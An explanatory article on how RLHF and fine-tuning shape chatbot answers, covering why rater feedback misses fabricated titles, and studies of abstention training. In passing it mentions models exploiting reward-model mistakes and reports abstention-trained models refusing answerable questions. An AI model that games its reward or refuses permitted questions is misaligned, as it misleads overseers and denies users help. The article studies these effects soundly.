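# How human raters and fine-tuning shape chatbot answers, and which errors rater feedback misses

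## How a chatbot is trained after it has learned from text

A chatbot such as ChatGPT starts as a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. This first phase, pretraining, gives the model most of its command of language and most of the facts it can reproduce, but it does not reliably teach the model to answer questions. Developers add that in a second phase, post-training, in which people write example answers and judge which of the model's own answers are better. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI made standard for language models in 2022 with its InstructGPT models.

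Professional raters readily mark down an answer that wanders off the subject, but they often approve one that recommends a book that doesn't exist. The training process largely determines why ratings catch the first error and miss the second, and how this affects a chatbot that answers questions in far more fields than its raters know.

### What a base model does

A base model is a language model that developers have trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or chunk of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. According to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), base models are usually trained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and one trillion tokens take up roughly 3 to 5 terabytes. The training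 objective measures how well the model predicts the token that actually came next in the text, regardless of whether the text is true or answers a user's question.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, quoted on Willison's blog (2023), explained that a person who enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words most likely follow that sequence in a vast body of English text. This differs from asking who first walked on the Moon, but the difference is not visible in the answer because "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to both questions.

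The effect of this training is visible when the likely continuation of a prompt is not an answer. Lambert gives the example of "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a paragraph about American politics might. Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot built on that base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

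*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports two failures by GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When asked what a certain list did in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options without choosing any. Both outputs are reasonable guesses at how a web page would continue, because writing exercises tend to come in lists and exam questions tend to come with options.

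GPT-3 was not short of the ability to answer, at least not always. On the code question it did give an answer about half the time. Users could also push it towards answering with a few-shot prompt, a prefix that shows several requests with suitable responses before the real request. Finding a good prefix took some skill: two of the paper's authors held a contest in which each spent an hour looking for one. (Lambert adds that newer base models are more flexible than this, because developers now mix better data into the later stages of pretraining.)

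### The three steps in outline

Post-training in the InstructGPT manner has three steps.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Raters receive a request and write the answer they would want the model to give. Training then raises the probability of each token in that answer, given the request and the tokens before it. This is still next-token prediction, but on a small collection of good answers. The model that comes out answers questions.
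2. Preference comparisons and a reward model. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to the same request, and a rater ranks them from best to worst. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which is a second language model with its final layer replaced so that it puts out a single number. Training pushes that number up for answers that raters preferred and down for answers they rejected. From then on the reward model can score answers that no person has read.
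3. Reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers a fresh request, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning, since a model that chases the score too hard learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved chatbot's answers.

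Chatbots are trained on human judgements because many goals are easy for people to judge but very hard to write down as a formula. Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games. Lambert gives the example of a backflip, where almost anyone can say which of two attempts looks better but few people could write an equation for a good one. Being helpful is another such goal. Because the technique optimises for what people can evaluate, it should struggle where people can't easily check the answer. For example, a person can't tell whether a novel exists just by reading a recommendation for it.

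### InstructGPT's raters, data and results

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as raters, whom they called labelers, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A four-part screening test checked whether candidates agreed with the researchers on which text was sensitive and how to rank answers, and whether they could write good responses to delicate requests. For the fourth part, they named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. No part directly covered fact-checking, though the ranking exercise may have tested some of that skill. Nineteen raters answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters of them were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American.

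The requests came partly from the raters themselves and partly from customers who were trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website.

| Step | Training requests | Written by raters | Sent in by customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
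| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

These numbers are small compared with trillions of tokens. The example answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens, about a sentence, for requests that raters had written. The rankings provided more data than the number of requests suggests, because ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36. To save money, the researchers had a single rater judge most comparisons. Where they measured agreement between raters, it was about 73%.

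The customers' requests were mostly open-ended. Of those used for the reward model, about 46% were for a piece of writing, 12% were questions to answer from general knowledge, and 11% were for ideas or suggestions. Only a small share, such as requests for summaries, came with a text that a rater could check the answer against.

Raters compared answers from the largest InstructGPT model and GPT-3, both with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on new requests from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. Much of that margin is presumably due to GPT-3 often not answering at all. The fairer comparison is with GPT-3 given a well-chosen few-shot prompt, which InstructGPT beat 71% of the time, give or take 4 points. Raters preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion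 parameters, to GPT-3 without the few-shot prompt. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned one team's quirks.

A win in these comparisons means that a rater preferred one answer to another, but it doesn't measure whether the answer was true. The researchers tested truthfulness separately and found improvements on some measures.

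Post-training took far less computation than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning run took 60. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded that post-training on this scale mostly "unlocks" what the base model could already do and can teach it little that is new. If that is right, whatever a chatbot of this kind can reproduce about novels comes almost entirely from pretraining, and the raters influence how it uses that material and what it does when it lacks the material to answer.

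Developers have since added automated graders. For tasks with checkable results, a method that became popular in 2025 replaces the reward model with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) summarises how the program works: it matches the final answer in mathematics or executes the code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes extending this method to rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that an automated grader applies to an answer. Developers still use preference comparisons, but Lambert notes that much of the feedback in them now comes from AI systems.

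### Six kinds of error

"Hallucination" is the usual word for statements a chatbot makes up, but it is too broad. Ouyang and colleagues reported it only for closed-domain tasks, where the answer should use only the text supplied with the request. Other writers apply it to any false statement. It helps to separate the errors by what a rater would need to catch them.

- An off-topic answer, or an off-topic part of one, does not do what the request asked. GPT-3's three extra story requests are an extreme case. The rater needs only the request and the answer.
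- An incoherent answer does not hang together as language or as reasoning: sentences break off, or a conclusion has no connection with what came before it. The answer alone gives it away.
- A self-contradictory answer makes two claims that cannot both be true, for instance that a book is its author's first novel and, a few lines later, that it is the sequel to the author's earlier one. The answer is again enough, for a rater who reads attentively.
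- An answer is unfaithful to a supplied text when it adds to that text or misreports it. A summary that includes a detail missing from the article is unfaithful even if the detail happens to be true. The rater has to compare the two texts, but has both at hand.
- A factual error is a false statement about something that exists. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin, GPT-3 described the pumpkin as a strong magnet. Most people can reject that from memory. A wrong publication date for a minor novel is the same kind of error, and almost nobody can.
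- A fabrication presents as real something that does not exist, such as a title, a reference or a quotation. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT went along with the question and reported the views of "some experts", who do not exist.

A false claim is a fabrication, rather than a factual error, if the thing it describes doesn't exist. Naming the wrong author for a real novel is a factual error, but crediting a real author with a novel that nobody wrote is a fabrication. A rater can confirm that a date is wrong by finding a source that gives the right one. For an invented novel, the rater won't find a source stating that it doesn't exist, so they have to search for the novel, find nothing, and decide that the search was thorough enough.

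### Five novels about beekeepers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for five published novels about beekeepers. Real users send similar requests. Ouyang and colleagues wrote sample requests to show what their customers typed, and one was "What are 10 science fiction books I should read next?" They also observed that InstructGPT did worse when a request combined several conditions, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. The beekeeper request has three conditions: the books must be published novels, they must be about beekeepers, and there must be five of them.

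Three answers come back. Each gives titles and authors, with a line about the plot.

Answer A lists five real novels. Four are about beekeepers. The fifth is about a whaling voyage, and its plot line describes it correctly. That item is off-topic, though nothing in the answer is false. (Had the plot line put a beekeeper on board, the answer would contain a factual error as well.)

Answer B lists five titles that all fit the request, but only three of the novels exist. The other two have invented authors and believable plots, and they look just like the real entries.

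Answer C lists three real novels about beekeepers, followed by a statement that the model is not sure of any others. A statement within an answer that the model does not know something is called an abstention. Answer C contains none of the six kinds of error, but it lists two fewer books than the user asked for.

A rater who sees only the screen will count five suitable books in list B, four in A and three in C. A user who takes the lists to a library will find four suitable books from A and three each from B and C, and will also spend time looking for two books from B that are not there.

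## What example answers teach, and how they can teach a model to invent

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a request $x$ and an example answer with the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$. Training adjusts the model so as to reduce a number called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to one token of the example answer, given the request and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.7 to the loss, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9. Some developers divide the sum by $T$, so that long answers don't count for more than short ones.

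The loss falls only when the model gives the rater's wording a higher probability. As in pretraining, the loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true. It also doesn't depend on whether the model could have supplied the facts unaided. The tokens the model least expects add the most to the loss. In an answer about novels, those tend to be titles and surnames, so training most strongly raises the probability of words for which the model may have no basis.

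### What the examples teach well

Example answers differ in their facts but share a form. They respond to the request, stay on topic, use a helpful and fairly formal tone, and stop when they are done. The model learns this form quickly because doing so lowers the loss on almost every example.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on short factual questions. The models learned the question-and-answer format after one or two passes through the data, before they had learned most of the new facts in it. The researchers then froze most of the network and trained only its attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. The model still learned to answer, with 95% accuracy on training questions whose answers it already knew, but it learned only 1% of the new facts.

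Learning the form doesn't take many examples either. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) cite LIMA, a competitive chatbot that Zhou and colleagues made in 2023 by fine-tuning a base model on 1,000 good examples.

Staying on the subject is part of this form. Every example demonstrates it, and the request contains what the model needs to do it. But naming a real novel requires a fact that the request doesn't contain.

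### The knowledge-mismatch argument

Researchers usually say that a model "knows" a fact if it can produce the fact when prompted. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023 that example answers cause trouble when they contain facts the model doesn't know in this sense.

According to the news site The Decoder, Schulman's talk compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If an example asks "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and answers "Sci-Fi", a fact already in the graph, the model learns to give answers that are in the graph. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The answer is *Solo*, but if that fact is missing from the graph, the model learns to answer even when the graph has no answer. Both example answers are correct, and the person who wrote them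 can't tell which one is harmful.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described how example answers can teach a model to invent. When the model lacks the fact in an example answer, fine-tuning may make it memorise that single question and answer. This does no harm but is of little use, since the examples are there to teach the model to answer other questions. Or the model may generalise, and learn to produce answers of the right kind with no knowledge behind them. Goldberg confined the argument to requests for knowledge. In a closed-domain task such as a summary, the supplied text contains the facts, so the example doesn't train the model to state facts it lacks.

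Example answers can also teach a model to withhold what it knows. Goldberg described how this can happen when developers fine-tune a base model on the answers of someone else's chatbot, which may have abstained on questions the base model could answer. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) had already made the more general point that a model imitating a person also copies the person's confidence, which suits what the person knows. Where the model knows less, it guesses and sounds just as confident.

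Suppose a rater answers the request for five novels about beekeepers with five real titles. The base model saw three of them on thousands of web pages during pretraining, and the other two hardly at all. Training on this answer teaches the model to recall the three familiar titles, but for the other two it raises the probability of words that the model had no basis to predict. The model may memorize those two titles, but many examples of this kind also teach it to write five entries with a title, an author and a plot whether or not it can recall five. When the next user asks for five novels about lighthouse keepers, the model produces a list like answer B, in which two of the books don't exist.

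A more cautious rater might list the three titles they remember and say they aren't sure of any others. If the base model could correctly name five, training on this answer teaches it to leave out the other two, even though neither rater wrote anything false.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. The first was that, by OpenAI's figures, the InstructGPT model hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than its base model did. But those figures came from closed-domain tasks, which Goldberg's argument doesn't cover. The second objection is harder to dismiss. Fine-tuning usually changes the whole network, as pretraining does, so the model may learn that the film's title is *Solo* without learning to invent answers.

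### What happens when a model learns new facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, with questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which questions the model could answer, they asked each one in ten different few-shot prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. One answer was generated by taking the most probable token at each step, and the other 16 were sampled with some randomness. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

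They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and fine-tuned the model on each. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did almost no harm: removing them from the training set barely changed the result. After 50 passes the model could reproduce every example, and its accuracy on new questions had dropped. A simple formula described the pattern well:

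accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 × (share of examples unknown and learned)

Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it. When the training set held only unknown facts, the fine-tuned model was tested on questions that the base model had got right in all ten prompts. It answered 96% of them correctly at the best stopping point and 56% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training data, so learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

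The objection is partly right, because a model can learn the new fact, but it learns slowly and loses other facts in the process. Gekhman and colleagues took the spread of the damage as a sign that the model had learned to answer without grounds, much as Schulman had predicted. But they mostly measured the loss of facts the model used to have, whereas Schulman's argument is about facts it never had.

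Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to testing that. Their reasoning starts from the loss. When a training question is wholly unfamiliar, the model can't work out the particular answer, but it can still reduce its loss by making a good blind guess, one that does best on average over all the unfamiliar examples:

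$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, y_i)$$

In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this mix whenever a user asked it something unfamiliar.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions. In the first copy's training set, A, B, C and D were the correct answers equally often. In the second's, the unfamiliar questions all had B or C as the answer. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second's towards 50% each for B and C, whichever letter was correct.

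The same thing happened when the model answered trivia questions in its own words. A model fine-tuned on correct answers to every question, familiar or not, gave more false answers as the test questions became less familiar. This illustrates the knowledge-mismatch argument, since every training example was true.

The fallback is easier to recognise in longer answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on plot summaries of books and films. It described a Hobbit film accurately, but for *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, it invented a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. Its summaries of unfamiliar works were about as detailed as those of famous ones. An automated check found that, on average, only 45% of the facts in the model's summaries were true.

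This is relevant to the beekeeper novels because it suggests that the examples determine what a guess looks like. If raters answer requests for obscure books with a title, an author and a line of plot, the model's guesses will include all three.

### Why known facts get lost

Kaplan and colleagues re-examined why models lose facts during fine-tuning, and found an explanation that competes with Schulman's. They first repeated the 2024 experiment on three newer open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In the main run, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall like this when the training set contained only known facts.

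Next they made up places and assigned them to countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million made-up places, the realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. Names of an intermediate kind did intermediate damage. A general habit of answering without knowledge doesn't explain this difference, because the model knew neither sort of name and both should have done equal harm.

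Kaplan and colleagues concluded that new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model becomes more likely to say that Milan is in Greece too. Similarly, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a model that had learned new facts became more likely to give the answers it had learned, even in irrelevant contexts.

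A habit of guessing might not show up on Milan, because the model may have learned to guess only about names that look like codes. But Kaplan and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that its representations of real places shifted about twice as far after training on realistic names as after training on codes. Interference explains this better than a habit of guessing does.

The two effects seem best treated separately. Interference is probably the main reason models lose facts they had. But Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning, so their experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a user asks for a novel the model never encountered. Kang's results are better evidence on that point, and they support Schulman.

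The effect on known facts is also smaller with ordinary training data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of requests and answers, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points below the base model. They reduced the drop from the peak to 1.7 points by penalising the model for moving away from an earlier copy's probabilities. The penalty protects facts the model already has but doesn't supply the ones it lacks.

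Developers can also leave out examples that contain facts the model doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta matched its Llama 3 examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. But it may not be enough for the model to barely know a fact. *PRISM* (2026) cites work by Ghosal and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts led to generic, plausible answers even when the model had the relevant knowledge.

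### Writing "I don't know" into the examples

Developers can use facts the model doesn't know to teach it to abstain, instead of discarding them. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the base model each training question and compared its reply with the correct answer. They kept the correct answer in the example and added "I am sure" if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

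Gekhman and colleagues tried replacement on a training set in which half the facts were known and half unknown, changing the answer to every unknown one to "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it now answered only 58.7% of all questions. Out of 1,000 questions, the ordinary model got 430 right and 570 wrong, while the abstaining model got about 363 right and 224 wrong, and declined 413. Abstaining avoided about 346 wrong answers but lost about 67 right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does much harm, but not if the user would have checked the answer anyway.

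The "I don't know" answers have to be attached to the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues compared a model trained with "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar example with one trained on the same number of these answers scattered at random. The first model abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained about equally often regardless of familiarity.

R-Tuning's results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, their largest model (13 billion parameters) scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less than one point, and on one test in unfamiliar subjects it scored 74.6, below the 78.1 of the ordinarily fine-tuned version.

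Later work has focused on the drawback of teaching models to say "I don't know", which is that they also decline questions they could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces these needless refusals to two causes. First, the model may process two questions in much the same way even though the training examples pair one with an answer and the other with "I don't know", so it also learns to refuse questions it could answer. Second, the model learns some of the missing facts during fine-tuning, but the examples still train it to abstain on questions about them.

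*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models can use both retrieved documents and what they remember, shows how much fine-tuning for abstention can reduce a model's attempts at answerable questions. After one such method, Trust-Align, a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of correct abstentions rose from 57.0% to 89.7%, but it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions, while models without Trust-Align attempted at least 78.7%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell slightly, from 60.5% to 57.4%, so it was hardly picking out the questions it would have got wrong. The test was hard for Trust-Align, which teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, even if the model remembers it.

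A written instruction to abstain is no substitute for training. According to *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), leading models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even with explicit permission to abstain and a warning of severe penalties for errors. A trained model may still need the instruction. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on such questions fell to zero.

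All these methods are easiest to apply to questions with a single short answer. A list of novels needs something like answer C, which abstains on only part of the request. Kang and colleagues point out that such partial answers can be expensive to collect. Someone has to find out which titles the model can name correctly before writing the example, and the same example could teach a later model that can name more to leave some out. Schulman proposed using examples to teach a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning, where the training signal comes from raters' judgements, to teach it when to do so.

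## What raters are asked to do

Schulman's plan to teach a model when to express doubt works only if raters prefer a list of three real novels to a list of five that includes two invented ones. Their preference depends partly on the criteria developers give them, whether their job includes checking facts, and how much of their reasoning ends up in the training data.

### One task from request to review

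Procedures differ between projects, but enough is public about two of OpenAI's, InstructGPT and Project Lily, to follow a single task from start to finish. In Project Lily, hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes the project based on leaked internal documents.

Suppose a Project Lily contractor opens a dashboard and picks the request for five published novels about beekeepers. The contractor reads what the user wrote, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. The username is hidden, but a summary of what that person has used ChatGPT for may appear above the request. The contractor then summarises what the user is asking for. This step matters because the rater is not the person who asked and, as Ouyang and colleagues warned, may misjudge what the user wanted.

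InstructGPT raters then gave each candidate answer an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it failed to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, contained violence, or gave harmful advice. One question was about hallucination, but the researchers reported its results only for closed-domain tasks, which don't include listing novels. On a later screen, the rater ranked all the answers from best to worst and could mark some as tied.

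At first, the researchers also asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped that question because raters had to speculate about how someone would use the answer. Raters can settle most of the narrower questions that replaced it just by reading the answer.

Project Lily contractors rate and critique the answers, and a second contractor may then review their work. A later report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), describes instructions for these reviewers, who write feedback and look for signs that the first contractor used AI, such as repetitive wording or suspiciously fast work. Looking for these signs doesn't establish whether a recommended novel exists, and a reviewer who doesn't search for the titles is no better placed than the first contractor to notice that two are invented.

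### What each format records

Developers can ask for the same judgement in several formats. Suppose a rater has to choose between answer B, which includes two invented novels, and answer C, which lists only three real ones. The rater has searched for every title and found that two of the novels in answer B don't exist.

| Format | What the rater enters | What the developer learns | What the developer doesn't learn |
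|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | C is better | Which answer won | By how much, and why |
| Slider from 1 (B much better) to 8 (C much better) | 7 | How strongly the rater preferred C | Why |
| Separate scores per criterion | B: follows the request 6, truthful 2 | What kind of fault B has | Which titles are invented |
| Free criticism | "I can't find the second or fourth novel anywhere" | Which titles are suspect, and on what grounds | How much the fault should count against B |

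A pairwise vote for C doesn't show why the rater chose it, since a rater who prefers short answers would cast the same vote. The reward model has to infer what the winning answers have in common from many other comparisons. A slider also records how strongly the rater prefers C, but not why. Separate scores narrow down the reason if the developer included a criterion for the fault. Free criticism is the most specific of the four, but someone has to turn it into a training signal, and two raters may describe the same fault in different words.

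Developers don't necessarily train on all the ratings they collect. InstructGPT's reward model learned only from the rankings, and its developers used the 1-to-7 scores and yes-or-no answers to evaluate the models. If a rater flagged an answer for hallucination but still ranked it first, the reward model learned to score that answer above the others.

Now suppose the rater hasn't looked anything up. B looks complete and C looks two books short, so the rater votes for B, moves the slider to 2, gives B full marks for truthfulness and writes "five good suggestions". A more detailed feedback format doesn't help here, because the rater hasn't noticed any error to record.

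Most formats also give raters no way to record "I couldn't tell whether these books exist". A rater can write that in a free criticism, but can't express it by picking an answer or setting a slider. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers. People with no opinion will often give one if the form requires it.

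### Whether checking facts is part of the job

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT's raters to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer follows the user's intention, uses clear language and doesn't ramble. A harmless answer doesn't harm people, property or institutions. A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead. For example, a summary shouldn't add details that are missing from the original, and no answer should state that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. Raters could catch the added details by comparing the summary with the original, and the false claim about Clinton from general knowledge. The definition of truthfulness also ruled out "information with questionable authenticity", which describes a made-up novel well, if the rater has reason to question whether it exists.

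While collecting training data, the researchers told raters to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that these were what they really cared about. Raters could still prefer the less truthful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

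A rater who knows that two of the five novels are invented would probably mark answer B down under either order, because a book that doesn't exist can't help someone who wants to read it. The order matters more to a rater who only suspects that one title is invented. If helpfulness comes first, the five relevant suggestions clearly count in the answer's favor, and a vague suspicion is a weak reason to mark it down.

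The researchers were considering putting truthfulness first in training, mainly by having the model refuse some requests, but they worried that it would learn to refuse harmless ones too. Later, models trained to say "I don't know" had much the same problem.

The paper includes an excerpt from the instructions for the final evaluations. The excerpt makes truthfulness a criterion but doesn't tell raters to look anything up. It leaves them to decide whether to check a claim, even though they sometimes can't judge truthfulness properly without checking.

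In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) gave raters a simpler task. They saw two answers and moved an eight-point slider towards the more helpful one, meaning the one they personally found more useful. Truthfulness was not a separate criterion. The slider had no midpoint, so a rater who thought the answers equally good had to pick 4 or 5, which recorded a slight preference. Lambert warned only about faults that raters could see in the text itself: answers that break off, only promise to do the task, or turn into an imaginary conversation between a human and an AI.

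Defining helpfulness as personal preference means raters don't have to interpret an abstract word, but they may still judge different things. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. The rater who wants information might check a title that the others would ignore.

Lambert told raters who didn't know a topic to do "some light research" or skip the task. His example was a request for a conversation between Harry Potter and Hermione, sent to a rater who has never heard of them. This is sensible advice, but it relies on raters noticing that they don't know the topic. Someone who has never read a novel about beekeepers still knows what a novel is and what a beekeeper does, so a request about such novels won't seem unfamiliar or prompt a search. Skipping keeps blind guesses out of the data, but if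 many raters skip obscure subjects, the reward model is trained on few comparisons about them.

One of Project Lily's guides calls for "helpful and accurate assistance" in a clear, natural and suitably warm style, but accuracy seems to play a small part in practice. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which summarised Cox's reporting, the contractors don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. They judge whether an answer addresses the question, and whether it is sycophantic, patronising, full of emojis or written in stock AI phrases. They also mark down answers in which the chatbot claims to have a human life, for example by saying it likes to do something "as a chef". One reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves.

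An invented novel with a believable title is not an obvious mistake, so a Project Lily contractor could follow these instructions carefully and still approve answer B. Tom's Hardware inferred that at least one other team at OpenAI probably evaluates ChatGPT's accuracy separately, which would be a reasonable division of labour. But a rating of style and relevance doesn't measure accuracy, so a developer shouldn't read it as evidence that the answer is true.

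Elsewhere, fact-checking is a large part of the job. In Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), journalists who rated answers for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said this included detecting hallucinations. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, scored answers against a rubric and looked up scientific and mathematical claims. When a user asked about Hamlet's soliloquy, she had to verify that the analysis matched current thinking. Several of the journalists compared the job to spot-checking a news story, where the checker concentrates on figures, proper nouns and stated facts. Titles and authors' names are proper nouns, so a rater who checks this way would have a fair chance of catching answer B, but might miss the error if the two or three titles they checked were real.

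The time needed for checking depends on how many answers a rater has to compare. Nine lists of five novels contain up to 45 different titles, so at a minute per search, a single request could take up to 45 minutes. Neither Lambert's instructions nor the InstructGPT excerpt sets a time limit, although InstructGPT's rating screen had a running timer. Partika worked mostly in blocks of 30 minutes, which at that pace is enough to look up the titles in six lists. OpenAI's contractors also may not use AI for their work. On a strict reading, this rule stops them from asking a chatbot whether a novel exists, which is probably wise, since the chatbot might wrongly confirm that it does.

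### Contractors who don't do the work themselves

Some contractors break the rule. One told Cox they used AI because they "needed a little boost", and shared what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another claimed that people are let go "all the time" for using AI. Mercor, which hires contractors for this work, confirmed that it removes anyone it catches.

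Another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, described trying to sabotage the training by choosing answers at random or picking the worst one. The contractor wasn't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

These individual accounts from anonymous sources show that such things happen, but not how often. According to an internal document, more than ten thousand people worked on some OpenAI projects, so even many dismissals could be a small share of the workforce.

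The three kinds of misconduct would also do different damage. Random choices add noise, which other raters' votes can outweigh. Deliberately bad choices push the training in the wrong direction, though enough honest raters can outweigh those too. Contractors who pass on an AI's choices also pass on its mistakes, and if many of them use the same chatbot, they will all pass on the same mistakes.

### How often raters agree

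Honest raters also often disagree. InstructGPT's main raters, who were screened with a test, agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A separate group hired without the test agreed on 77.3%, so screening doesn't seem to have made the raters' choices more uniform. In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, researchers and raters chose the same answer about 63% of the time.

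With two answers to choose from, people who click at random agree half the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 73% gives $p \approx 0.84$, so about one vote in six goes to the worse answer. At 63%, $p$ is about 0.75, and one vote in four goes to the worse answer. These conversions are rough because real comparisons vary in difficulty and some have no better answer.

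The model also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is the assumption most likely to fail for fabrications. If neither of two raters searches for the novels, both will probably prefer answer B, which raises the agreement rate even though both are wrong. A high rate suggests that raters apply similar standards, but those standards may have nothing to do with whether the books exist.

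### Swapped choices and swapped labels

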